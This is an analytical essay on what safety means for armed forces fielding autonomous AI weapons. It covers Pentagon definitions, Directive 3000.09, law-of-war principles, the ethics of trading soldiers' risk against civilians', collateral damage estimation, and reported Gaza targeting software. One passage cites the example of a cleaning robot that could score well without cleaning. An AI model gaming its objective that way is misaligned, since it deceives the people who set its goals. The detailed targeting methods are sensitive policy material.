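# Redefining safety in armed forces that use autonomous AI systems

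## What safety means in armed forces

*System Safety*, by Fairley, Pyster and Squires, starts from the most general definition of safety, freedom from harm. This definition works well enough for a bridge or a hospital but fits armed forces badly, because they exist partly to inflict harm, deliberately send their own people into danger, and often fight among civilians. Their staffs have therefore split safety into narrower ideas: preventing accidents with equipment, protecting troops from the enemy, keeping weapons from hitting the wrong targets, and sparing civilians. Companies that build AI added another meaning, that a model behaves as its makers intended.

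A gunner who picks each target can weigh these aims against each other at the time, well or badly. Software that selects targets, recommends them or fires by itself takes over some of that judgment, so somebody has to decide beforehand whom the system must avoid killing and who is responsible when it fails.

The US Department of Defense, or Pentagon, publishes enough of its rules to show how one large military divides this work. (It has also used the name Department of War since an executive order of September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for members of Congress.)

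### The official senses of safety

System safety is the engineering practice of finding hazards in equipment and reducing them to a level that a named official accepts. The Department of Defense's standard for this practice, *System Safety* (2012), known as MIL-STD-882E, defines safety as "freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, occupational illness", or damage to equipment, property or the environment.

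Taken literally, that definition of safety would make every loaded missile unsafe. The related definitions narrow its meaning. A hazard is a condition that could lead to a mishap, and a mishap is an event that *unintentionally* causes death, injury or damage. Risk combines how bad the mishap would be with how likely it is. A missile that explodes in its launch tube has therefore caused a mishap, but one that kills the enemy crew its operator aimed at has not. Engineers aim for acceptable risk rather than zero risk, within the limits set by cost, time and military usefulness. Their first choice is to design the hazard out, followed by reducing it, adding protective devices, adding warnings and, last, relying on procedures and training. For hazards that could kill, the standard advises against relying on procedures and training alone, which includes instructing an operator to watch a screen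 and intervene.

The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering is responsible for system safety, and an Air Force office collects comments on the standard. On its web page, *System Safety Engineering*, the Under Secretary's office commits the Department of Defense to systems "safe for Warfighters and for the public". The public was less prominent in the standard in 2012, which already required engineers to consider effects on the public when they looked for hazards, but whose foreword mentioned protecting personnel, equipment, property and the environment. In *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, two Pentagon system-safety officials, DeLuca and Vega (2024), described how a later amendment added civilian harm to the foreword, defined the term, and included civilian-harm requirements among those that a weapons programme must identify and pass on to its contractors.

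Force protection means measures that keep a military's own personnel and equipment from harm, in practice mostly from hostile acts. The Department of Defense's main public instruction on one part of it, *DoD Antiterrorism Program Support to Force Protection* (2025), covers troops and their dependents, the department's civilian employees and the families who live with them abroad, and contractors as far as their contracts provide. It does not cover foreign civilians who live near a base. Doctrine allows commanders to protect a wider group in some cases. *Thoughts on Force Protection*, from the National Defense University Press, quotes a joint publication under which a commander's protective task can extend to American noncombatants and to the forces and civil infrastructure of friendly nations if the mission requires it. A companion publication on multinational operations allows for the protection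 of any noncombatant.

The safety aim most closely related to autonomous weapons is preventing unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The term comes from the US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. The Under Secretary for Policy is responsible for the directive, while the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees the standards for testing and safety certification. This aim also allows some risk. The directive defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean never engaging targets.

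Friendly fire, an attack that mistakenly hits one's own or allied forces, falls under both this heading and force protection. It was the main worry of Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), who wrote to the Pentagon to ask how a planned update of the directive would protect American troops. He asked about autonomous weapons, less autonomous ones, and software that only recommends targets.

The protection of civilians rests on the law of war, and three of its principles matter most here:

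- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: they must not attack if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: they must take feasible steps, when planning and carrying out an attack, to verify the target and to keep civilian harm low.

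The Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates legal guidance on autonomous weapons, and the armed services must have lawyers review each weapon before buying or modifying it. Because the law allows some civilian deaths, the Pentagon has a broader policy term, "civilian harm". The Under Secretary for Policy also issued the 2023 instruction on civilian harm, which DeLuca and Vega quote. It covers civilian casualties and damage to civilian objects that result from military operations and, as far as practicable, the loss of things like water, power and medical care. A death counts whether or not the attack was lawful.

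To an AI developer, a safe model is one that does what its designers intended, including in situations they did not foresee. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) presents this sense alongside the military engineer's. Green, a Navy system-safety engineer who gave the talk in a personal capacity, borrowed an example from AI research, an imaginary robot that cleans an office. The robot might disturb its surroundings while pursuing the mess, find a way to score well without cleaning anything, or fail to cope with a building unlike the one it trained in. The danger comes from the gap between what the designers wanted and what they managed to specify, and the example involves neither an enemy nor the law of war.

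No single Pentagon office is responsible for safety in this sense. Under Directive 3000.09, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer issues guidance on testing the AI in a weapon, and works with the research office to turn the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into requirements that engineers can test. The newest presidential policy, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the update of the directive in June, defines eleven terms, but safety is not one of them. Its standards for military AI are reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. Steerability is the ability to shape a system's behaviour towards a given set of objectives. These properties are useful, and engineers can test for at least some of them, but they describe how well a machine follows instructions, so a weapon could have all four and still kill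 people whom nobody had told it to spare.

### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm in general, including harm from faults and accidents, whereas security concerns harm that an opponent causes on purpose. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) gives aviation and nuclear engineering as homes of the first word, and airport screening as a home of the second. Its occasion was the British government's decision in February 2025 to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, with a focus on harms that have a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud. The group's objection was that a focus on misuse alone resembles worrying about who flies an aeroplane and ignoring whether the aeroplane works. (Chinese, it points out, uses one word, *ānquán*, for both ideas.)

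Armed forces cannot separate safety from security as neatly as a civil regulator can, because adversaries are always trying to make their equipment fail. In Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense includes jamming, decoys and cyberattacks in the same definition of failure as coding errors and operator mistakes. Gallego raised a case that involves both safety and security. If the United States could lose access to a host country's bases or airspace after an accident with an American weapon, an adversary has a reason to cause one by manipulating a system that the Pentagon fielded in haste. The victims would be the same as in an accidental malfunction, but a test programme that looked only for malfunctions would have missed the danger.

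The distinction between safety and security still matters for drafting. NSPM-11 defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. An interceptor that no enemy can hack could satisfy that definition even if it regularly dropped debris on houses.

### Who chooses the target

Writers on autonomous weapons often speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". The Pentagon sorts weapons more concretely, by who selects the target.

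The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon selects individual targets or a specific group of targets, and the weapon, once activated, should engage only those. It may do much by itself on the way to them. This is roughly what people mean by a human in the loop. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes early versions of the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition that a human pilots until the final dive and that can keep pursuing the chosen target if the data link breaks. It also describes the drones that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025. Operators picked the final target groups on their screens, but the drones could adjust their course, recognise aircraft and detonate after losing the signal.

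An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Israeli Harpy, which searches for and destroys enemy radar transmitters, arguably already met this definition in the early 1990s. According to Ukrainian intelligence, the more recent Russian V2U uses AI to find, choose and strike targets where jamming has cut off radio control.

An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself, but it is designed to let an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. This is called having a human on the loop. Many defences against missiles and drones work this way because the crew may not have time to approve each shot.

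The same machine can move between these categories when its owner changes the settings or the orders. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop. Yet its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator must make the final decision on each target, which would put the human in the loop. Pentagon policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require either arrangement, so a person need not approve every attack.

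A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets while a person formally decides. Suppose a program lists fifty buildings as probable command posts, an officer approves forty of them in an afternoon, and aircraft hit them with ordinary guided bombs. The bombs are not autonomous, because a person selected the targets, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the program, which is not a weapon system. These classifications are the same whether the officer examined each building with care or clicked through the list.

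*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argues for closing that gap by treating the whole software chain behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from that June. The new text foresees a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones where "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both statements can be true, since the doctrine was describing a possible future and the official was describing the present, but rules drafted now have to cover both.

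### Where autonomy and protection conflict

Autonomy may make both troops and civilians safer. NSPM-11 presents AI as a way to protect troops and to make operations precise enough to reduce harm to civilians, and a fast interceptor may well save both a base and the village next to it. Autonomy becomes a safety problem when the way a system works conflicts with protective doctrine, the checks and habits that forces use to prevent the deaths of people they mean to protect. This conflict arises in three ways.

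The machine's speed can leave no time for the required checks. If an attack drone flying at 50 metres a second comes over a ridge three kilometres away, the crew has a minute to respond. If twelve come at once, it has five seconds for each, less the time the interceptors need to fly. Nobody can properly verify a target, or check what lies underneath it, in five seconds. The operator still has a stop button, so the supervision is intact on paper. According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine predicts that AI will raise the tempo of operations and suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas.

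The machine's objective or its data can also leave out a protected group. Green lists the usual causes: training data that do not represent every scenario, data that lack rare cases, and a model that its developers optimised for the wrong measure. A team might train an interceptor on recordings from a desert test range and score it on the share of drones it destroys. The recordings would include no villagers and the score would not count harm to them, even though nobody on the team decided that villagers don't matter. More speed or computing power would not fix this, and a human with ten spare minutes might not notice the omission if the display shows only what the model tracks.

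Finally, reducing the risk to troops can raise the risk to civilians, even when the machine works perfectly. If the crew sets the interceptor to fire at weaker evidence, fewer attack drones get through but more harmless aircraft are shot down. If the crew sets it to strike farther out, the debris misses the barracks but falls on people who live farther away. In its 2012 standard, the Department of Defense warned more generally that a measure optimised for one discipline may create hazards in others. Officials tend to obscure this trade-off. In a release on speeding up counter-drone weapons, which appeared in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, the Pentagon promised no compromise to "public or Service member safety", which implies that one setting can always protect both groups.

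### An invented case

A base stands two kilometres from a village. Its drone defence is operator-supervised, meaning that it detects targets, selects them and fires by itself, but a sergeant can cancel the launch. One night an attack drone approaches over the village rooftops. The system fires a missile that destroys the drone, but debris from the missile falls through a roof and kills a villager.

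The system-safety engineer sees an unintended death from a foreseeable hazard, and checks whether the hazard log lists falling debris and which official accepted the risk. The accident statistics may or may not include the death, since it happened in combat. The force-protection officer reports a success, because the drone never reached the base and nobody there was hurt. The policy official responsible for Directive 3000.09 may find no unintended engagement, because the commander wanted the system to attack hostile drones and it attacked one. The death would change that finding only if it amounted to collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

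The lawyer agrees that the drone was a lawful target. Under the other two principles, the lawyer considers whether the expected danger to the village was excessive given what the drone could have done to the base, and whether the unit could have put the launcher where it would hit drones over open fields. Whatever the lawyer concludes, the civilian-harm staff record one civilian killed. The developer checks the logs and finds that the model behaved as intended, since it identified the drone correctly and fired within its limits. A colleague who remembers the cleaning robot might object that the model's objective was badly specified because it gave no weight to the houses below.

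If the drone had instead been a crop sprayer belonging to the villager, the policy official would have an unintended engagement to deal with, and the developer would have a misidentification to explain. If an enemy had caused this by feeding the radar a false signal, the security staff would have a case too. The force-protection officer would still report that nobody on the base was hurt.

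## Whose lives the rule protects, and how soldiers are weighed against civilians

A different launch site might have saved the villager but let a drone reach the barracks. Anyone who writes a rule for such a system has to decide how much extra danger soldiers should accept to protect civilians outside the base.

The law of war does not say how to weigh soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) traces this gap to the treaty rule on precautions, which requires attackers to do everything "feasible" to spare civilians. The drafters never defined "feasible". During the negotiations, some governments wanted it to cover the success of the military operation, a reading that the Red Cross's commentary rejected as too broad. Luban does think the law protects civilians equally regardless of nationality, so the legal minimum of care is the same for a foreign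 village as for one at home.

### The argument over priority

An Israeli doctrine challenged that equal treatment. In 2005 Asa Kasher, a philosopher at Tel Aviv University, and Amos Yadlin, a general who later headed Israeli military intelligence, published principles for fighting terrorists who live among civilians. They ranked the lives a state should try to spare: its own civilians first, then uninvolved foreigners in territory it effectively controls, then its own soldiers in combat. Uninvolved foreigners in territory outside its control came after the soldiers. The philosopher Jeff McMahan calls putting soldiers ahead of these foreigners the "priority of combatants", and defines it as rejecting an older view that soldiers must, up to some point, accept greater risk to spare civilians.

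The ranking rests on what a state owes its soldiers. A conscript is a citizen whom the state has put in uniform, so the state owes that person a reason for every danger. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, Kasher and Yadlin (2016) imagined a soldier asking for that reason. They accept defending the country's citizens as a good answer, but they think nobody has justified adding danger only to spare a terrorist's neighbours in a place the state does not control. They also dispute the common assumption that soldiers are always safer than the civilians around them, because the enemy aims at soldiers, who walk into mines and tunnels, while civilians can often take cover or leave after a warning.

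Kasher and Yadlin required proportionality and further efforts to reduce civilian deaths through warnings, delay and precise weapons. They objected only to risks that soldiers run solely to reduce harm to bystanders, and called it absurd to say that they wanted no risk to soldiers at all.

Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, and Michael Walzer, the American who wrote *Just and Unjust Wars*, attacked the ranking in The New York Review of Books in 2009, a few months after Israel's Cast Lead operation in Gaza. They argued that the only distinction that matters is between combatants and noncombatants. In their main thought experiment, which Luban retells, Hezbollah captures an Israeli kibbutz and the Israeli army has to retake it. The people trapped inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah brought along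 as shields. Margalit and Walzer found none of these cases in which the soldiers would be justified in taking less care.

Kasher and Yadlin answered that a kibbutz is in Israel and therefore under its effective control. Margalit and Walzer replied that an army in control of a place does not have to fight its way in. Their reply seems stronger, but they were less convincing on how much risk they wanted soldiers to take. Walzer asked for "some risk", short of suicide or wrecking the mission, and Kasher and Yadlin objected that every brigade commander would interpret this as he liked. That is a serious objection for anyone who has to turn the principle into a machine's settings.

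They also disagreed about warnings. Kasher and Yadlin pointed to more than 150,000 telephone calls that Israel made to people in Gaza. Margalit and Walzer recalled the "free-fire zones" of Vietnam, where American forces told civilians to leave and then treated the area as empty. Some civilians stayed because they were old or ill, were caring for someone who was, or had nowhere to go. An army that takes its warnings seriously has to find out who is still there, usually by sending someone to look.

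*Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* gives the name “as-if” thesis to Margalit and Walzer's position that a commander should weigh foreign civilians as if they were the commander's own. The position covers only the harm that soldiers themselves inflict. In a later exchange, Margalit and Walzer made clear that the United States owes Afghans neither health care nor schooling.

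Luban builds on the same distinction. He argues that soldiers have a special duty to protect fellow citizens from the enemy, which they don't owe to strangers, but that they owe everyone the duty not to kill bystanders with their own weapons, just as a driver must be as careful of pedestrians abroad as at home. Soldiers may choose to take heroic risks for their own people, but the minimum care they must take to avoid killing bystanders is the same whoever the bystanders are.

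He also offers something closer to a number, the risk transfer ratio, for an army that can fight either at close quarters or from a distance:

*risk transfer ratio = extra risk to civilians from fighting at a distance ÷ extra risk to soldiers from fighting close up*

Luban's example is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who was ordered to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out. In Luban's invented odds, a warning gives Richards a 50% chance of injury if Germans are in the cellar. Without a warning he is safe, but any civilians inside are certain to be hurt. The ratio of the civilians' risk to his is therefore 2 to 1. If only one in ten occupied cellars holds Germans, Richards's risk per cellar drops to 5% and the ratio becomes 20 to 1. (Strictly, it is 18 to 1 with one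 civilian per cellar, since only nine of the ten hold civilians, and higher if families hide together.) People in danger tend to think about what happens if the enemy is there and forget how rarely that is the case.

Luban argues that the ratio should never exceed one, because a soldier's life and a civilian's are worth the same. He thinks military honour may require a ratio well below one, since the soldiers' own violence creates the danger. He rejects the argument that a soldier is also a military asset who may save others later, saying that it counts the soldier twice and that the dead civilian might also have saved lives, for example as a surgeon. He also rejects the argument that voters will abandon a war with many casualties, because it would give the most licence to kill foreigners to the country whose public is least willing to accept casualties.

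Luban admits that armies can seldom calculate the ratio, and that a 50% chance of injury may be too much to ask of Richards whatever the ratio is, so a rule would also need a ceiling on the soldier's absolute risk. The one-to-one limit is also his reading of the treaty language on proportionality, which does not state it. And the limit applies only when one tactic's only advantage over another is that it saves soldiers. If the distant strike also destroys a headquarters that the close attack would miss, commanders will weigh that advantage too.

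### What armies have done

The sociologist of war Shaw (2004), in *Risk-Transfer Militarism and the Legitimacy of War After Iraq*, looked at how Western forces had weighed soldiers' lives against civilians' in practice. Shaw collected rounded estimates for four campaigns.

| War | Western troops killed by the enemy | Civilians killed directly by Western forces |
|---|---|---|
| Gulf, 1991 | 250 | 3,500 |
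| Kosovo, 1999 | 0 | 500 |
| Afghanistan, 2001–03 | 60 | 1,000–10,000 |
| Iraq, 2003 | 140 | 3,750–9,900 |

These totals are not risk transfer ratios, because they do not show what would have happened if the pilots had flown lower or if infantry had gone in. Shaw also grants that Western forces killed far fewer civilians than in Vietnam or the world wars, and usually more enemy fighters than civilians. Much of the risk passed to the enemy's soldiers and to local allies on the ground. He objects that repeated small massacres were accidental only in a limited sense. Nobody intended any particular one, but planners knew that this way of fighting would produce some, and accepted it because it limited their own side's losses and the political damage.

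*Whose Life Is Worth More?* criticises this account as too static, since armies sometimes change the order of protection in the middle of a deployment. This matters in practice to whoever drafts the rule, because a weighting that somebody can change overnight, in a settings menu or a classified order, gives no one lasting protection.

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher at the US Naval Postgraduate School, concluded that armies fighting justly are obliged to use remotely piloted aircraft, a view many officers share. He relied on his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in *Killing from a Safe Distance* (2022). It holds that someone who orders another person to achieve a good goal must not expose that person to potentially lethal risk, unless the risk helps to achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. The safer means must also not violate justice or make the world worse,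 conditions that enthusiasts sometimes omit. The principle therefore does not justify protecting a pilot by bombing less accurately. Strawser was writing about drones that people fly, but *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) extended the principle to machines that act by themselves.

### When a robot can take the soldier's place

A gunman is firing from the top floor of a building with families on the floors below. Kasher and Yadlin discussed almost this case in 2016. The army can bomb the building, send infantry in to bring the families out, or use an armoured tractor to start collapsing the walls so that the families leave and the gunman surrenders. They chose the tractor. They rejected the infantry because it puts soldiers in great danger and makes success less likely, and the bomb wherever a less harmful way exists.

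An armed robot that can climb the stairs does the tractor's job. The 2005 principles ranked soldiers' lives above the neighbours' lives, but sending the robot puts no soldiers at risk, so the ranking gives the army no reason to prefer the bomb. The mission could still be a reason to bomb. If the gunman is about to launch a rocket at a town and the robot needs twenty minutes to arrive, Kasher and Yadlin would still support bombing, provided the strike was proportionate.

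Robots are harder to fit into Margalit and Walzer's argument. Walzer treated soldiers' willingness to take risks as the evidence that an army means to spare civilians, and using a robot provides no such evidence. Olsthoorn sensibly answers that if an unmanned aircraft can fly lower and slower, see better and kill fewer bystanders, sending a pilot instead would endanger both the pilot and the bystanders just to prove the pilot's courage. The army can show that it means to spare civilians by letting the robot wait, hold fire when there is doubt and, if necessary, be destroyed.

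Luban's ratio becomes stricter with a robot on the stairs. Fighting at close quarters then puts no more soldiers at risk than bombing does, so the denominator is zero, and any extra danger to the families makes no soldier safer. Strawser's principle also supports using the robot, on the same condition as before.

So these writers disagree about infantry but mostly agree about the robot. Their agreement depends on the robot being available and able to tell a gunman from a teenager with a broom, and on how the rule is worded. Force protection officially covers equipment as well as personnel. If a rule lets a system accept more civilian risk "for force protection", the system may shoot at someone in a doorway who might be a civilian in order to save itself. A drafter who agrees with Luban should write "personnel" instead, and treat the loss of a machine as a loss of money and capability.

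Some uses of autonomous systems still involve a trade-off between soldiers' safety and civilians' safety. The drone defence in the village case is a machine, but its settings still affect how risk is divided between the people in the barracks and the villagers. Soldiers who resupply the robots are also exposed. In all these cases, the rule still needs to set how much weight soldiers' lives get relative to civilians' lives.

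Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, proposed two conditions for an armed robot to be acceptable. First, civilians must face a lower risk of wrongful death from a force that includes robots than from an all-human force. Second, the risk from the force with robots must be as low as is technically feasible. A robot that meets both conditions may still sometimes kill a civilian by mistake without anyone being to blame.

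Simpson and Müller compare using autonomous systems to building a dam above a valley that floods. The dam could burst, which is a new danger, but the villagers are better off as long as they are less likely to drown than before. It does not matter that the dam's owners live on a hill and face no risk. Simpson and Müller reject the view that everyone must share the risk equally, because it would forbid making some people safer unless everyone could be made safer.

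The weakness is in *r*₁, because an "all-human force" could mean careful infantry or the high-altitude bombing in Shaw's table. A manufacturer allowed to choose the comparison will choose the bombing. The second condition limits this problem because it does not depend on what humans would have done, but somebody has to enforce it each time a better sensor comes on the market.

### What the public will accept

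Shaw and Luban both suspected that governments shift risk to foreigners because voters at home will not tolerate casualties. *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), by the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, tested how willing Americans are to kill foreign civilians to spare their own soldiers. A representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which Iran attacks an American ship, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. The president can march on Tehran, which is expected to kill 20,000 more American soldiers, or try to shock Iran into surrender with a nuclear strike on the city of Mashhad. The researchers varied the number of Iranian civilians the strike would kill, and some respondents read about conventional bombing instead.

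About 56% of respondents preferred the nuclear strike to the ground war when the strike was expected to kill 100,000 civilians, and about 48% still did when the expected toll was two million. In Luban's terms, the strike trades five civilians for each soldier at the lower toll and a hundred at the higher. About two-thirds preferred bombing to the ground war when conventional bombs would kill the 100,000. About six in ten said they would approve of the nuclear strike if the president ordered it, whichever death toll they had read.

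Later work qualifies this without overturning it. In *The Stopping Power of Norms* (2020), Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the conventional-bombing version and found that Americans widely regard attacks on civilians as wrong, and that raising questions of ethics and law lowered support for the strike. In *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran related experiments in the United States, Britain, France and Israel, and found that Americans were not alone in being ready to use nuclear weapons when they expected better results from them.

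The experiments are poor evidence of how the public would judge an interceptor's settings, because respondents risked nothing and the Iranian scenario involved deliberately destroying a city, which the law forbids. They do suggest that a government that quietly accepts five foreign deaths to save one soldier has little to fear from voters, so the rule has to protect foreign civilians.

### How the weighing becomes a number

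Targeting officers need something more definite than a principle, so the US military uses collateral damage estimation. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff set out the method in *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009, revised in 2012). It has five levels, and the analyst stops at the first one where the danger to civilians looks low.

1. The analyst confirms what the target is, checks it against the list of places that forces must not strike, and looks for civilian buildings within the widest range of the weapon's effects.
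2. If there are any, the analyst checks whether a general class of weapon, such as guided bombs, could hit a target of that size without reaching them.
3. The analyst then considers particular warheads and fuzes, looking for a combination with a smaller radius.
4. Next come refinements, such as the direction of attack, a fuze that detonates underground, or the way nearby walls would absorb the blast.
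5. If civilians are still within range, the analyst estimates how many will be killed or injured.

Only the fifth level produces a casualty figure. In outline, the analyst multiplies the floor area affected by the usual number of occupants for that type of building and time of day, and then by the fraction likely to be hurt. In an invented example, a block of flats has 10,000 square feet inside the danger zone, and a quarter of the people in that area are likely to be hurt. With four people per 1,000 square feet at night, the estimate is ten casualties. With two by day, it is five. The estimate depends heavily on the occupancy figure, which is often a planning assumption rather than a count of the people there.

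The method leaves out some dangers, including weapons that malfunction and people who happen to be passing. It also relies on the analyst having identified the target correctly, and an estimate of bystanders can't correct a mistake about the target. In August 2021, an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul, seven of them children, after officers mistook an aid worker for a bomber.

The commander compares the result with a casualty threshold, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs approval from a higher level or is refused. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq the threshold was 30, and strikes above it went to the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld. In July 2003 Michael Gordon reported in The New York Times that commanders had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. In April 2016 Tom Vanden Brook reported in USA Today that in some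 areas commanders fighting Islamic State could accept up to ten expected civilian casualties.

A threshold of this kind determines who must approve a strike, but it does not make the strike lawful. The commander must still judge whether the harm is excessive for that particular target, since thirty deaths may be defensible if the target is a missile battery but not if it is a lorry.

### Gaza: Gospel, Lavender and the reported thresholds

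Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 combined thresholds with software that produced targets quickly. One system, Gospel, recommends buildings and other structures as targets, while another, Lavender, marks people. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said before the war that Gospel could produce 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had once found about 50 a year.

Most of what is public about Lavender comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for *"Lavender"* (2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. The officers described a program that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 of them. A check of a sample had found the program right about 90% of the time. Some officers said they spent around 20 seconds on each name before authorising a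 strike, mainly to confirm that the target was male. Early in the war, according to these officers, the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 to kill a senior commander.

They also described how a program estimated the number of people in a house. If half of a neighbourhood had left, it counted a home that normally held ten people as holding five. That estimate may be far too low for a house where relatives from elsewhere had taken shelter, even if it is right on average for the whole district.

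The Israeli military denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, and that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that analysts had to examine each target independently, and that officers assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike and did not attack when the harm would be excessive. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

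The officers were anonymous, and outsiders cannot inspect the software. There is separate support for the thresholds in a New York Times investigation from December 2024. Patrick Kingsley and colleagues described an order of 7 October 2023 that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. They found that in earlier conflicts officers had often had to avoid any civilian harm, could sometimes risk five people, and could only rarely risk ten or more. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces had followed the law.

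The disagreement over whether Lavender "identifies" people or only sorts a database matters less for a drafter than it may seem. Either way, a 10% error among the names officers approve puts people on the list who should not be there. Estimates of civilian deaths omit these people because the analyst has entered them as targets. The wording of the threshold also matters, because an order to "risk" no more than 20 civilians counts everyone in danger, while an American estimate counts those the analyst expects to be hurt. If 20 civilians each have an even chance of dying, the first figure is 20 and the second is 10.

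### A limit on each strike leaves the total open

Suppose a rule forbids any strike expected to kill more than 5 civilians. Staff find 1,000 targets within the limit, with an average of 1.5 expected deaths each, or 1,500 in total. Then the army installs software that doubles the list by adding similar targets.

| | Targets struck | Average expected deaths per strike | Expected civilian deaths in total | Strikes over the limit |
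|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human staff | 1,000 | 1.5 | 1,500 | 0 |
| With target-finding software | 2,000 | 1.5 | 3,000 | 0 |
| With software and more precise weapons | 2,000 | 0.75 | 1,500 | 0 |

The total doubles even though every officer has complied with the rule. Weapons that halve the harm of each strike only return the total to its original level. If the software also has a 10% error rate and each target is one person, the longer list adds about 200 people who were never militants and whom the table does not include.

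The old limit on civilian deaths per strike worked partly because analysts were slow. When a team needed days to build a target, the number of strikes stayed low without a written rule. Faster software allows more strikes, and the additional targets are likely to be less important, since staff working by hand would have dealt with the most valuable ones first. If the limit stays at 5 while the typical target falls from a battalion commander to a guard, the army accepts the same number of deaths for less military advantage. A drafter could lower the limit for minor targets, which is the opposite of what Abraham's sources described.

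Applying Simpson and Müller's first condition to the whole campaign exposes the problem. If a million civilians live in the area, the average person's chance of being killed rises from 15 in 10,000 to 30 in 10,000 when the army starts using the software, although each strike is as careful as before. Fewer people may die overall if a faster campaign ends sooner, but the army should have to show this by comparing deaths for the same military result rather than deaths per strike.

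One remedy is to limit the total number of civilians endangered across all strikes. According to Kingsley and colleagues, Israel set a similar limit on 8 October 2023, when an order allowed strikes in Gaza to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. The army dropped the limit two days later. Military officials told them it was a precaution to restrain the number of strikes, but a scholar they consulted worried that officers might treat it as a quota.

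The law judges each attack by itself, but under a hard ceiling on expected civilian deaths, a unit that had used up its allowance on Monday might have to let a rocket crew fire on Tuesday. An enemy who knew the number could also exploit it by staying close to civilians until the allowance ran out. A softer limit avoids most of these problems by pausing only strikes on minor targets. The pause begins when the running total of expected deaths passes a set figure, or when strikes per day rise well above what they were when the commander set the per-strike limit. It lasts until a senior officer has compared the estimates with the deaths that investigators have found. Urgent defence against an attack in progress can continue meanwhile. The count has to include people whom the army killed as targets and later found to be civilians, or the software's mistakes will make the civilian toll look lower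 than it is.

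## Which events count as safety failures

A running total of civilian deaths needs a rule for which deaths to count. In the US military, different offices keep separate records of accidents and civilian harm. The record an event enters determines who investigates it and whether the engineers who built the system have to re-examine the system.

### The accident record

The Department of Defense's *Mishap Notification, Investigation, Reporting, and Record Keeping* (2011), usually called Instruction 6055.07, governs how the department records accidents. The 2019 version defines a mishap as an unplanned event that damages the department's property or hurts its people. Harm that the department's activities cause to outsiders or their property also counts, so a foreign villager can in principle be the victim of a mishap. A safety officer uses a short chart to decide whether an event qualifies,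 checking first whether it caused death, injury, illness or damage, and then whether anyone intended that outcome. If no one did, the event is a mishap, and the officer then checks it against a list of 21 exemptions.

The worst consequence sets the class of the mishap:

| Class | Death or injury | Damage, 2019 text | Damage, services' figures from October 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Death or permanent total disability | $2 million or more | $2.5 million or more |
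| B | Permanent partial disability, or three or more people in hospital | $500,000 or more | $600,000 or more |
| C | At least one day off work | $50,000 or more | $60,000 or more |
| D | Any other recordable injury | $20,000 or more | $25,000 or more |

Officials revise the dollar thresholds, so a drafter should refer to "a Class A mishap" rather than copy a figure. Engineers who forecast risk under MIL-STD-882E, the system-safety standard, use a separate scale whose top category starts at $10 million. On both scales a single death is enough for the top category, so a malfunction that kills one person gets the same grade as one that kills a hundred.

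After a Class A or B mishap involving a weapon or another system, the office that manages the system must analyse the contributing hazards and recommend changes to the equipment. The Department of Defense standard MIL-STD-882E also instructs engineers to use mishap data when they look for hazards, and requires officials to accept the risk again if accident reports show that it is higher than they thought. An event that is not recorded, or is recorded in a low class, may therefore never reach the people who could fix its cause.

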